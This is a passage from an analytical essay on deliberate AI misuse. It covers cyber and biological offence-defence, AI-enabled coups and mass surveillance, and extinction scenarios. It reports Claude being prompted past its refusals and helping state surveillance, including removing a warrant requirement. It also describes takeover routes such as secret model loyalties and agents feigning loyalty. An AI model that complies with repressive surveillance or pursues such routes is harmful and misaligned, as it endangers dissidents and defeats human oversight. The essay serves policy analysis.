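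Amodei wants a law that would block the training or deployment of models beyond certain levels of capability unless safety and security improve to match, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). This would restrain careless American rivals, but it would not by itself bind a Chinese lab that publishes its models, and one such lab makes the best open-weight models for hacking.

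The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, often a critic of Anthropic, accepts that for today's systems safeguards "do solve most of the problems" in practice. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the company's standard "woefully inadequate" for what it is building. His judgement of today's safeguards seems generous about hacking, because attackers have done well with less protected models. For mass killing, no published case contradicts it, though this may be due as much to the difficulty of laboratory work as to the filters.

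### The case against restriction

When malicious use is rare, nearly everyone a filter stops can be innocent. Suppose one session in 10,000 is malicious and the filter flags 5 per cent of all sessions. Even if it catches every malicious session, 499 of every 500 it flags are harmless.

Safeguards severely restrict legitimate work in biology. Two months after launching Fable 5, Anthropic narrowed its biology filter, which cut the number of requests passed to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. The change mostly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. The filter still covers virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic concedes that Fable is not yet usable for professional biology or drug development. The company's own specialists used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. Laboratories without approval don't get that help, so patients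 may wait longer for treatments.

Security researchers have a similar complaint, and the dispute over the June bypass supports it. Anthropic (2026) said the bypass had only given access to routine defensive work, and that every model it tested, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one demonstrated attack. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play the incident down, but if it was right, the filter had been blocking defenders from capabilities attackers could get elsewhere. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began letting ordinary users search source code for flaws.

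Restriction also lets a few companies decide who may use the best tools. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares this to one company's attempt to own "the front door to the web". Its examples of users who didn't have to ask permission include a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava plants on a phone without a signal. Users of open-weight models also can't lose access overnight, as Fable's customers did in June. A hospital or a small security firm can adapt such a model to its own systems without sending anyone its data.

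These are strong reasons not to ban open-weight models in general, which Mozilla says the US government considered in the summer of 2026 and rejected. They are weaker reasons to publish a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, because a speech model or a plant-disease detector doesn't need that ability. Too much restriction is also easier to correct than a dangerous release. Anthropic loosened an overly strict filter within two months, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

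## Will defenders gain as much from AI as attackers?

Beyond the safeguards that developers apply to their models, defenders can reduce the harm itself by repairing the software that criminals attack or slowing the spread of a disease. They can use AI for this work too.

This is the basis of a serious objection to premise 6. A software company can use a thousand agents to search its own programs for flaws before any attacker looks. It has the source code, can fix the flaws it finds, and can often send the fixes to every customer overnight. Banks, technology companies and governments also have far more money than most criminals, so they can run more and better agents. Restricted release gives some of them the best models months early. If defenders use these advantages well, attackers could have fewer targets even as their agents improve.

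Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue for relying on such defences in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think safeguards in the model will always be weak, because a model can't see what its user intends. Defenders who receive a fraudulent email have more information. Email services can detect suspicious patterns, browsers can block malicious websites, and staff can learn what to look for. Companies have improved these protections against human fraudsters for decades and can adapt them to AI-written messages. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main checks where people order materials. They add that restricting models can hamper defenders more than determined attackers, who can train their own.

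In a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers have an important advantage. They expect AI to change the economy slowly because organisations take a long time to rebuild their work around a new tool, but an attacker doesn't have to wait for that. A hospital has to choose, buy and test a security product and train its staff, whereas a thief needs only an account. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk.

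They still take some comfort from history. Programs that find software flaws on a scale no person could match have been free to download for years and have become core tools of defence. But for a period in the early internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

Their remedy is to pay for better defences in places that lack them. This requires many agencies and lawmakers to work together, which they admit the US government is bad at. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, is gloomier. It says that governments have long been reluctant to pay for protection against threats that may never materialise, and it reports finding no satisfactory response to a world in which many people can create potent threats. The case that defenders could come out ahead is therefore good, but stronger than the case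 that they will.

### When both sides find more flaws

The offence-defence balance is how hard attacking is compared with defending, given what each side spends. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, the balance is 3 to 1. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) points out that this ratio can change as both sides spend more. For example, a wall along half a border does little good because an invader can go round it, so spending twice as much to wall the whole border is far more than twice as useful.

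They apply the idea to zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each at random, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The share left unrepaired is 1 − *D*/*N*, so the number of working flaws the attacker can expect to have is

*A* × (1 − *D*/*N*)

The table shows the result for a program with 100 flaws.

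| Flaws the attacker finds | Still working if the defender finds as many | Still working if the defender finds twice as many |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 25 | 19 | 12.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 0 |
| 90 | 9 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

If better tools let each side find 50 flaws instead of 10, the attacker's stock of working flaws rises from 9 to 25. If the tools keep improving until each side finds 90, the stock falls back to 9. Equal progress therefore helps the attacker first and the defender later. If the defender finds flaws twice as fast as the attacker, the attacker's stock still rises at first, but it peaks at half the size and falls sooner.

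Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automatic flaw-finding might follow this course. They also thought defenders might have an advantage because two automatic tools may find the same flaws more often than two people would. If both sides use similar models, the defender will already have repaired much of what the attacker finds.

Nobody knows how many flaws remain in any large program, so it is hard to say which row of the table best describes the present.

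### Where the result fails

The model counts flaws, but an attacker often needs only one. If each side independently finds 99 of the 100, the attacker can still expect to have about one that the defender missed (99 × 0.01).

The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but developers write new code every day. Suppose new code adds 20 flaws a month and each side finds 90 per cent of them. The attacker finds 18 and the defender misses a tenth of those, so the attacker gains nearly two flaws it can use every month and never runs out. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defenders would have a decisive advantage only if they could find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear.

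Some people who find flaws don't want anyone to repair them. Governments, for example, are widely believed to collect zero days for their own operations. In this model, an agency that finds a flaw and keeps it secret counts as an attacker, even if its own country's hospitals use the same software.

The most doubtful assumption is that finding a flaw means repairing it. Suppose the defender finds all 100 flaws and publishes 100 repairs, but a fifth of the machines never receive them. Those machines now have 100 flaws that anyone can look up, so better flaw-finding can expose them to attack even as it protects the rest. The exploit_agent system that Google discovered in 2026 turned published repairs into attacks on such machines.

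Many phones and browsers install software fixes automatically, which is one reason *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) judges that publishing a program's source code often helps defenders more than attackers. But in *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues write that critical infrastructure, such as power stations and waterworks, sometimes goes without fixes for years or decades because it has to run without interruption, its software's maker has closed, or other equipment depends on the old version. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes a similar problem in ordinary organisations. Big technology firms invest heavily in defence and some of the benefit reaches their customers, but many customers also run their own software, which they have to protect themselves.

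Even before AI agents were much use to attackers, most organisations repaired flaws more slowly than attackers exploited them. Google's Mandiant found that attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw in 2018 and 2019, but five days in 2023. Verizon's 2024 breach report found that organisations took about 55 days to repair half of the serious flaws known to be under attack.

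AI can both exploit software flaws and repair them. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, an American military research agency, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and repaired 43 of them. But a hospital still has to test a repair and find a time when it can switch the system off to install it, while an attacker can use an exploit as soon as it works.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

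PHP is a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released fixes for two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell. Under certain conditions, the flaws let an attacker run code on a server, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

Whittaker (2026) writes in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers found several of the bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, also says the maintainers knew. In 2026 a team called Calif, with some help from AI, built attacks that worked. OpenAI said that advanced AI had found the problem before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*), but that account omits the earlier discovery. AI helped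 to show that a neglected weakness was dangerous, and fortunately the people it helped wanted the weakness repaired.

Calif told the PHP Foundation about the flaws, and months of confidential work followed to get fixes to the largest web hosts before the public announcement. PHP moved the release forward after identifiers for the flaws leaked, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026). Attackers had already started by then. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October and says mass activity began shortly after the release. Whittaker thinks the earliest attackers either stole the details or found the flaws independently.

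By 26 October some attempts had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass exploitation (SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*). The security commentator Adrian Sanabria wrote in the second week that he had seen no evidence of a real breach and none of the publicly available exploits seemed to work.

Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the alarm was an overreaction. It is hard to tell a disaster that defenders prevented from one that was never likely. But Whittaker reports that millions of websites and servers still lacked the repairs at the end of October, and attackers would probably have broken into large numbers of them if the flaws had been easy to use. So the difficulty of exploiting the flaws may have mattered as much as the speed of the repairs. Whittaker concludes, "We got lucky,"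 but also thinks the secrecy worked.

A shortage of people slowed the defence. In *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, Daubois (2026) explains that a small group of volunteers and contractors handles the reports. One of them reads every report and tries to reproduce the problem before the team gives a verdict. Reports are increasing while the number of contributors stays about the same. If a team can check ten reports a week and agents help people send thirty, its backlog grows by about a thousand a year.

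EconoTimes reports that slow collective decisions and a lack of specialists delayed work on one flaw for months. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reports that another flaw became public two days after the October release and that PHP was still preparing the fix on 19 November. By then the flaw had been public for almost four weeks, which is a long time if an attacker's agents can write an exploit in hours.

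In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI was shifting the balance between attackers and defenders in ways that were hard to predict. The PHP case is modest evidence in the defenders' favor, because they had months of warning and attackers found the flaws unusually difficult to exploit.

### Before and after a pathogen is released

A developer can copy a software repair to a billion phones in days, but nobody can do that with a vaccine.

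An attacker has to complete several stages before releasing a pathogen, and defenders can stop the attack by blocking any one of them. Kapoor and Narayanan rely on this when they propose closer checks on dangerous materials and on orders for synthetic DNA. After the release, defenders have to detect the outbreak, produce a vaccine or treatment, and get it to people in time, and the response fails if any of these steps does. If each step independently has an 80 per cent chance of success, all three succeed only about half the time (0.8³ = 51 per cent).

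Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future work, but their analysis of missiles is a useful comparison. Suppose an attacker fires ten missiles, the defender fires two interceptors at each, and every interceptor has a 50 per cent chance of hitting. A quarter of the missiles, or 2.5 on average, get through. If both sides fire twice as many, five get through. Equal growth in attack and defence keeps helping the attacker here because the defender never becomes able to stop every missile. Biological defence resembles missile defence if every new pathogen needs its own vaccine, but it is more like repairing software if one measure works against many pathogens.

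Having the better model may not be enough for defenders either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that even a very capable protein model might not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a somewhat weaker one. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found AI favours offence in biosecurity, and Hendrycks and colleagues also think attackers have a significant advantage there. These judgements assume an attacker who can carry out the laboratory work, and the trial with novices suggests that this is a big assumption.

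### Screening, detection, clean air and vaccines

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Most of the large ones have done this voluntarily for years. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen, but a presidential order in May 2025 called for revising or replacing those rules. When screening is voluntary, a few companies that skip it can undo much of its benefit.

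AI has made screening both harder and better. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software sometimes missed them. They told the software's makers before publishing, and the improved software caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work.

If screening fails, defenders next have to notice the outbreak. Doctors may not recognise a new disease until many people are ill. Testing sewage can reveal it sooner, and several countries do this for known viruses such as polio. To find an unknown virus, laboratories have to read all the genetic material in a sample and look for anything unfamiliar that is becoming more common. AI could help greatly with that search, but so far only fairly small programmes collect the samples. If cases double with each round of infection, as in the earlier example, and a round takes five days, noticing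 the outbreak 20 days sooner means facing one-sixteenth as many new cases.

Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps can remove or kill airborne germs before anyone knows what they are. In the same imaginary outbreak, if cleaner air cut transmission by a quarter, each person would infect 1.5 others instead of two, and the twentieth round would have about 3,300 new cases instead of more than a million. If it cut transmission by half, the outbreak would stop growing.

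Nobody has measured how much cleaning indoor air would reduce infections across a whole city, and it does little against diseases that don't spread through the air. Few buildings other than hospitals and laboratories clean their air to prevent infection. AI adds little to this defence, because the main obstacle is paying for the equipment and installing it.

Vaccines are a clear example of how little faster design can achieve on its own. In January 2020, Moderna designed a Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. The first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, reached the British public about eleven months later. Testing, manufacturing and approval took nearly all of that time, so an AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved only a few days. AI might save more by helping to plan trials or run factories, but volunteers' immune systems would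 still need weeks to respond.

CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccine development, wants to have new vaccines ready within 100 days. The imaginary outbreak would go through 20 rounds of infection in that time, so even a vaccine this fast would come too late for many people unless something else had slowed the disease first. In August 2025, by contrast, the US government began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, which are among the quickest to make.

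### Who is likely to gain

Fraud exploits people, who can't be patched like software. But an email service or a bank can protect millions of customers at once, including those who don't know about the danger. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops with 43 experts on scams, violent extremism and other online harms. The experts expected attacks to outpace defences at first and AI to strengthen defences later. Their forecast is opinion rather than measurement, but it resembles the course Garfinkel and Dafoe predict for software. Fraud losses will probably rise before they fall.

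Defenders should eventually gain more than attackers in widely used software that updates itself, if they find flaws faster than developers add them. In neglected software, attackers will probably have the advantage for years. Buying an AI agent won't be enough for a small hospital, for example, because it also needs people and money to replace old machines.

In biology, defenders have their best chance before the attacker releases a pathogen, while the attacker still has to obtain materials and do difficult laboratory work. After the release, AI helps least with the slowest parts of the response. Measures such as air cleaning could change this, but they would have to be in place before the attack.

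*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions how useful it is to ask which side the balance favours, because the right policy is to help defenders either way. That is sensible advice for a government, but the argument from misuse depends heavily on how long any advantage for attackers lasts and what they can do with it. If thieves are ahead for three years, many people will lose money, some of which banks or insurers can replace. In the same period, a single success by someone trying to start an epidemic may be enough to kill millions of people, and later improvements in defence can't reverse that.

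## What could a government or company do with millions of obedient agents?

At $3 an hour each, the lower of the earlier cost estimates, a million agents would cost about $26 billion a year. No lone attacker could pay that, but a rich state could, and leading AI companies control enough computers to run that many. Amodei expects that the computers used to train a powerful model could then run millions of copies of it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar estimate in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies, if each needs no more computing power than a human brain. The range is wide because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 10,000.

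The argument from numbers therefore applies most directly to people who already have a lot of power. Motives for seizing power are also much easier to find than motives for engineering an epidemic. Davidson and colleagues cite a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Amodei thinks seizures of power probably deserve substantially more worry than attacks by terrorists and loners.

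### The people who can refuse

In August 1991, hardliners tried to take control of the Soviet Union. Elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and informers, and any of these people can refuse, leak or desert. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, warns that advanced AI could remove this check by doing these people's work.

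Suppose an illegal order needs 1,000 people, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of refusing or telling a journalist. The chance that all of them comply and keep quiet is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If obedient agents replace all but ten of them, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. Real people influence and frighten one another, so their choices aren't independent. Refusal has sometimes been the only check left, but it is unreliable, and history's worst regimes found plenty of willing helpers.

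Agents can refuse orders too, but a thousand copies of one model will probably all refuse or all obey, whereas a thousand soldiers might include a few who refuse. Whoever trains the model then has most of the influence over whether orders are followed, which used to be spread among the soldiers.

Carlini applies this to surveillance. In 1900, a government that wanted to follow a dissident needed a large team on the street. By the 2000s, one person at a desk could track almost anyone, but that person might still find the work wrong and speak up. He writes that a model "will never refuse to do the work". He also worries that cheap monitoring would let governments enforce every law, including those that nearly everyone breaks. Davidson and colleagues add that officials could enforce those laws only against their opponents.

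Errors might not restrain such a government. A system that wrongly flagged one person in 3,000 in a country of 60 million would put 20,000 innocent people under suspicion, but Carlini doubts that the people in charge would care.

Delegating to machines may also make the person giving orders behave worse. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people instruct machine agents on tasks that rewarded cheating. Participants sought more cheating when they could get it without telling the machine exactly what to do. Cheating in an experiment is very different from political repression, but a ruler who can tell agents to prevent protests in the capital without saying how may find it easier not to think about the methods.

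### How a few people could take over

Amodei describes four tools that a government could use to seize or keep power. Swarms of armed drones could defeat armies and follow citizens. Surveillance systems could read all electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, even people who have never said so openly. Personal AI companions could shape a user's opinions over years. AI advisers could plan strategy, including how best to use the other three.

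He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, because China combines advanced AI, an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. He ranks democracies that lead in AI second, followed by other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies. He wants the United States to stop selling chips to China and to supply AI to its own armed forces and those of its allies. These policies may be right, but they would also benefit Anthropic, the first by holding back its Chinese competitors and the second by bringing it customers.

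Within democracies, Amodei would ban the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He finds it harder to draw a line for autonomous weapons because they can also defend a democracy. His main fear about these weapons is that they need too few "fingers on the button", so a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

Davidson and colleagues describe how such a group might get control of a country:

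- A head of state buys military AI that obeys him even when his orders are illegal, perhaps because nobody specified whether he or the law comes first.
- An executive at an AI company has its models build a secret loyalty to him into their successors, which the armed forces later buy.
- Someone with much better hacking agents than everyone else takes over the army's robots.
- A company or official has AI design and build a private robot army before anyone notices.
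- An elected leader uses AI to win elections, prosecute opponents and replace civil servants, and gradually removes the limits on his power.

All of these routes need AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025, when the paper was written. The paper acknowledges that secret loyalties were then crude, easy to discover and hard to insert unnoticed. The last route is the most plausible in the near future, because it needs no robots and resembles what several elected leaders have done without AI. The paper makes no claim about how many leaders would try.

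### What governments have done so far

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes surveillance operations it disrupted between January and July. The table lists the main ones, with Anthropic's attributions.

| Actor | What Claude helped with | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service | A system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards on all three mobile networks | In use; the ban stopped only further work with Claude |
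| Two units tied to Iranian security agencies | Tools for identifying and profiling Iranians; one unit claimed 6,388 profiles in a year | At least one tool in use; 16 accounts banned |
| A probable contractor for Chinese state security | Analysis of over 100 WhatsApp groups and recruitment of informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria | Approached targets; no recruitment reported |
| A Chinese religious-affairs intelligence desk | Files on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures | Produced files until banned |
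| Chinese police and state security users | Daily reports on dissidents, and a list of 10 private citizens to "control" | Produced reports and the list until banned |
| A probable contractor for Chinese officials | Briefings from 15 to 30 or more foreign articles a day | Produced briefings until banned |
| S2T, a commercial intelligence company | Profiles of social media users in Iran and the Gulf, and over 255 fake personas | Stopped at the pilot stage |

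Three other Iranian actors worked on profiles of hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora, on spyware aimed at Iranians, and on parts of a system that combined number-plate recognition with phone tracking.

The Malian case is the clearest example of an agent replacing people who might have objected. One consultant used Claude to do most of the engineering for a national surveillance system. At his request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part that writes a file on any phone number. If he had used a team of human engineers, several people could have refused or warned a journalist. The system runs on local models, so Anthropic can't switch it off. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists, though Anthropic doesn't link any arrest to this system.

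Claude sometimes refused, so Carlini's "never" is too strong. When a Chinese user asked for a weekly report on suppressing unrest, Claude declined, but after further prompting it wrote guidance that named the ten citizens. It also refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but helped with much of the software they needed. A human engineer who had refused one of these requests would probably have been suspicious of the next.

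The same report covers nine influence operations. Anthropic rates most of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (one community on one platform) to 6.

| Actor | Scale | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| A Russian state-directed operator in the Central African Republic | Daily material for a radio station | 4 |
| Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Campaigns in six languages, over 100 channels | 3 |
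| An operator linked to United Arab Emirates officials | About 300 fake accounts, and ghost-written testimony for the UN | 3 |
| One supporter of Bangladesh's Awami League | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | 3 |
| LKM, a French advertising agency | About 70 fake news sites and 8,913 articles | 2 |
| BBS, a Turkish technology company | About 1,000 fake accounts aimed at Malaysian voters | 2 |
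| Media staff of an exiled Iranian opposition group | Impersonation of an activist, and profiles of people in Iran | 2 |
| A marketer in Kenya | Political tweets in batches of 50 | 1 |
| Four people producing Russian state media | Articles and broadcast scripts for several regions | Not rated; published and broadcast |

Most of this material drew little or no genuine attention. The largest real audiences came through state broadcasters, which had listeners before they started using Claude. AI now makes writing easy for everyone but doesn't supply an audience, so a government with its own radio station gains more from it than a marketer with fifty tweets.

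Independent evidence supports parts of these accounts. The investigative project All Eyes on Wagner tipped Anthropic off about the operation in the Central African Republic and had traced the radio station's funding to Russia's Wagner Group. In 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories used leaked Colombian military files to describe S2T's surveillance product. Neither investigation measured how much of the work AI did. The cases show that governments already use AI in place of analysts and engineers, but none involved close to a million agents, and none shows a government gaining power it lacked before.

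### Police, robots and rivals

A government with a list of dissidents still needs somebody to arrest them, and police and soldiers can refuse as long as they are human. Agents that exist only on computers also can't storm a parliament. Amodei replies that agents could take over existing robots, speed up the design of new ones, or direct people who never meet whoever is behind the orders.

Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and might eventually cost less than $1. But they say that building robots able to match people at every task will take significant technical progress. Cheap weapons may arrive sooner. Anthropic found a small group of Russian freelancers using Claude to work on software for drones that could choose targets, including people, and attack without human approval. The freelancers had tested the software in simulation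 and loaded code onto real hardware, but Anthropic reports no use in combat.

A coup may also need little force. Davidson and colleagues mention 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) and 10 in Ghana who overthrew their governments while the rest of the army stayed out. These cases weaken the objection about robots, but they also show that small groups could seize power long before AI, at least in fragile states. Coups have been rare in mature democracies, and proponents have yet to show that AI would change that.

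A second objection is that rivals would have agents too. This is a strong objection at present, because no company is far ahead. Amodei fears that the leader could use its AI to build better AI and get far ahead. Davidson and colleagues cite Davidson's forecast of a 40 per cent chance of three years' progress in the first four months after AI fully automates its own research. If that happened, a lead of a few months would be enormous.

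Rivalry between countries protects them from one another better than it protects citizens from their own government. Amodei imagines several powers that are each too strong for the others to conquer and that each repress a population with no powerful AI of its own.

### Restricting access or sharing it

Measures against lone attackers can make it easier to seize power. Restricting a dangerous model to one organisation gives terrorists fewer places to steal it from, but it also means that no other organisation has the model and could use it to resist a would-be dictator. Davidson and colleagues therefore oppose centralising AI development in a single national project unless other risks require it. They accept that one project might reduce racing and guard its models better, but outsiders would lack the expertise to check those models for secret loyalties, and the army would depend on one supplier.

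They suggest treating each ability separately. Help with strategy should usually go to everyone, hacking tools should go first to people who protect critical systems, and several government bodies should oversee military AI. This seems sensible, and it makes the conflict smaller than it first appears. Biological expertise is the most frightening ability for a loner to have, but it is of little use to a would-be ruler, who wants people alive to govern, so restricting it has little downside. The conflict is sharpest over hacking, which is useful to both loners and would-be rulers.

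On this view, Anthropic's division between Fable and Mythos is fairly harmless, because the public version is nearly as good at most other work. Unreleased models, like the one OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem, are a bigger concern. Anthropic's pause on general releases could also widen the gap between insiders and everyone else if its staff keep using the models it withholds.

Governments can use fear of misuse to justify repression. Samuel Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, describes surveillance that a government needs against people with dangerous AI, but that then spreads to other purposes and becomes permanent. Fear of tyranny can also be a reason for looser control, such as publishing model parameters so that no government has a monopoly, but this would help terrorists. Independent audits and reports to legislators avoid much of this conflict because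 they show what the strongest models can do without giving more people access to dangerous abilities.

Anthropic also wants the model to act as a check, so it tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". This could stop an executive who only gives orders, but not one who can retrain the model. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) object in *The Code Is Not the Law* that constitutional language risks hiding who really has power over the AI's behaviour. A model may also fail to recognise a coup, because the early steps can look like ordinary lobbying or security work.

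A commenter on LessWrong's *AI-enabled coups* points out that someone who seizes power with AI has to trust it and can't easily use people to control it. If the agents were only pretending to be loyal, they could then take power for themselves, turning misuse into loss of control.

### Is lasting tyranny an existential catastrophe?

To count as an existential catastrophe, a tyranny would have to cover all or nearly all of the world and last indefinitely, but it wouldn't have to kill anyone. Past dictatorships have ended when rulers died, their allies turned on them or foreign armies invaded. Davidson and colleagues think AI could remove the first two dangers by pursuing a ruler's goals long after his death and by replacing his allies. If he controlled only one country, other states might still bring the regime down.

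Martin rates this outcome as moderately to highly severe but low in plausibility, because totalitarian states are rare and a modest increase in authoritarianism is more likely. He says his ratings are based on intuition.

People who judge a catastrophe mainly by the future it destroys have reason to consider permanent world tyranny almost as bad as extinction. Those who count only deaths, or who care mostly about people alive now, may consider it much less bad. For a dissident in Mali or Xinjiang, it makes little difference whether the regime lasts fifty years or forever, and a government can ruin that person's life with far fewer than a million agents.

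## Could deliberate misuse lead to human extinction?

Causing human extinction would mean killing everyone, which is much harder than killing a great many people. An attack that killed 99 per cent of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive today would be by far the worst event in history, but about 80 million people would survive, roughly as many as lived three thousand years ago.

To cause extinction, an attack has to reach people on remote islands, in Antarctic research stations and on submarines. It also has to outlast everything survivors do to stop it, and leave too few people, or too damaged an environment, for humanity to recover.

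An attacker who needs only one success gains from making many attempts. An attacker seeking extinction may have to eliminate every community, because a single surviving one could be enough to restart the population. Suppose 100 isolated communities could each do this, and an attack has a 95 per cent chance of wiping out any one of them. If their fates are independent, the chance that it wipes out all of them is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. If they all share the same weakness, the chance is 95 per cent. The risk of extinction therefore depends heavily on whether a method that defeats one community's precautions would defeat everyone's.

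The survivors might also die out later. Grey and Segerie cite a 2020 analysis in which Rodriguez argued that a collapse with no recovery is possible but extremely unlikely.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

RAND's 2025 paper *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team asked only whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try.

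RAND's report "On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence" found no plausible way to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all the usable farmland.

Disease was harder to dismiss as an extinction risk. Vermeer thinks someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it infected. But a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and he says a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To cause extinction, the attacker would have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team could not determine whether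 disease was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out.

The third route was deliberate heating of the planet. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. Vermeer writes that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, would leave nowhere habitable. The RAND report calls this "a true extinction threat", but says AI's part is unclear.

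The quantity is a serious obstacle. Making 300 megatons over ten years would take a large industry producing about 80,000 tonnes a day. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that air samples showed somebody was secretly releasing about 13,000 tonnes of a banned gas a year. The heating plot would involve more than 2,000 times as much each year.

RAND concluded that none of the three routes would plausibly lead to extinction unless someone intended it, and that even then the attacker would face "significant constraints". An AI would need four things:

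- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems involved, such as weapons or factories;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection;
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

The study is limited to three known dangers, so it provides little evidence about technologies that nobody has invented. It gives no probabilities. It considers the dangers mostly one at a time, although, according to the study, an attacker could combine them, and a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. It also treats the AI as the attacker, whereas the argument from misuse is about a person who uses an AI.

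### What a person with agents could supply

A malicious person already has the murderous goal that the first condition requires, so his agents don't need one. The agents could also help with deception. Agents have already kept up false identities with thousands of people on dating apps, though hiding a chemical industry from inspectors for ten years is a different kind of task. Control over physical systems depends on who the person is. A head of state may already have the laboratories and factories, while a loner would have to hire them or break into them.

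The fourth condition is the hardest for misuse to meet. If an attack needs someone to hunt down the last survivors, the attacker has to survive his own weapon or leave the job to machines. Today's agents run in data centres that need staff, spare parts and a working power grid, so they would stop running as people died. Agents that could finish the job would need robots and self-maintaining power supplies, and they would have to keep following the attacker's orders after his death. Nobody would be supervising them, so this would closely resemble loss of control, even though a person had started it.

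Misuse in the ordinary sense could therefore cause extinction only through a method that needs no further action once it has started. The greenhouse gases would meet that requirement if anyone could make enough of them. An engineered disease would meet it only if it spread to the isolated communities by itself.

### Ord's one in thirty

The best-known estimate of extreme biological risk comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. In *The Precipice* (2020) he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics within a century at 1 in 30, compared with 1 in 10,000 for natural ones. Evolution favours diseases that spread and does not select for killing everyone, but a designer could aim for combinations of properties that evolution rarely produces. Ord also points to leaks from laboratories, to past state weapons programmes, and to the growing number of people who can do advanced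 biology.

The weakest link is again the last few survivors, whom the disease would have to reach even after they had isolated themselves.

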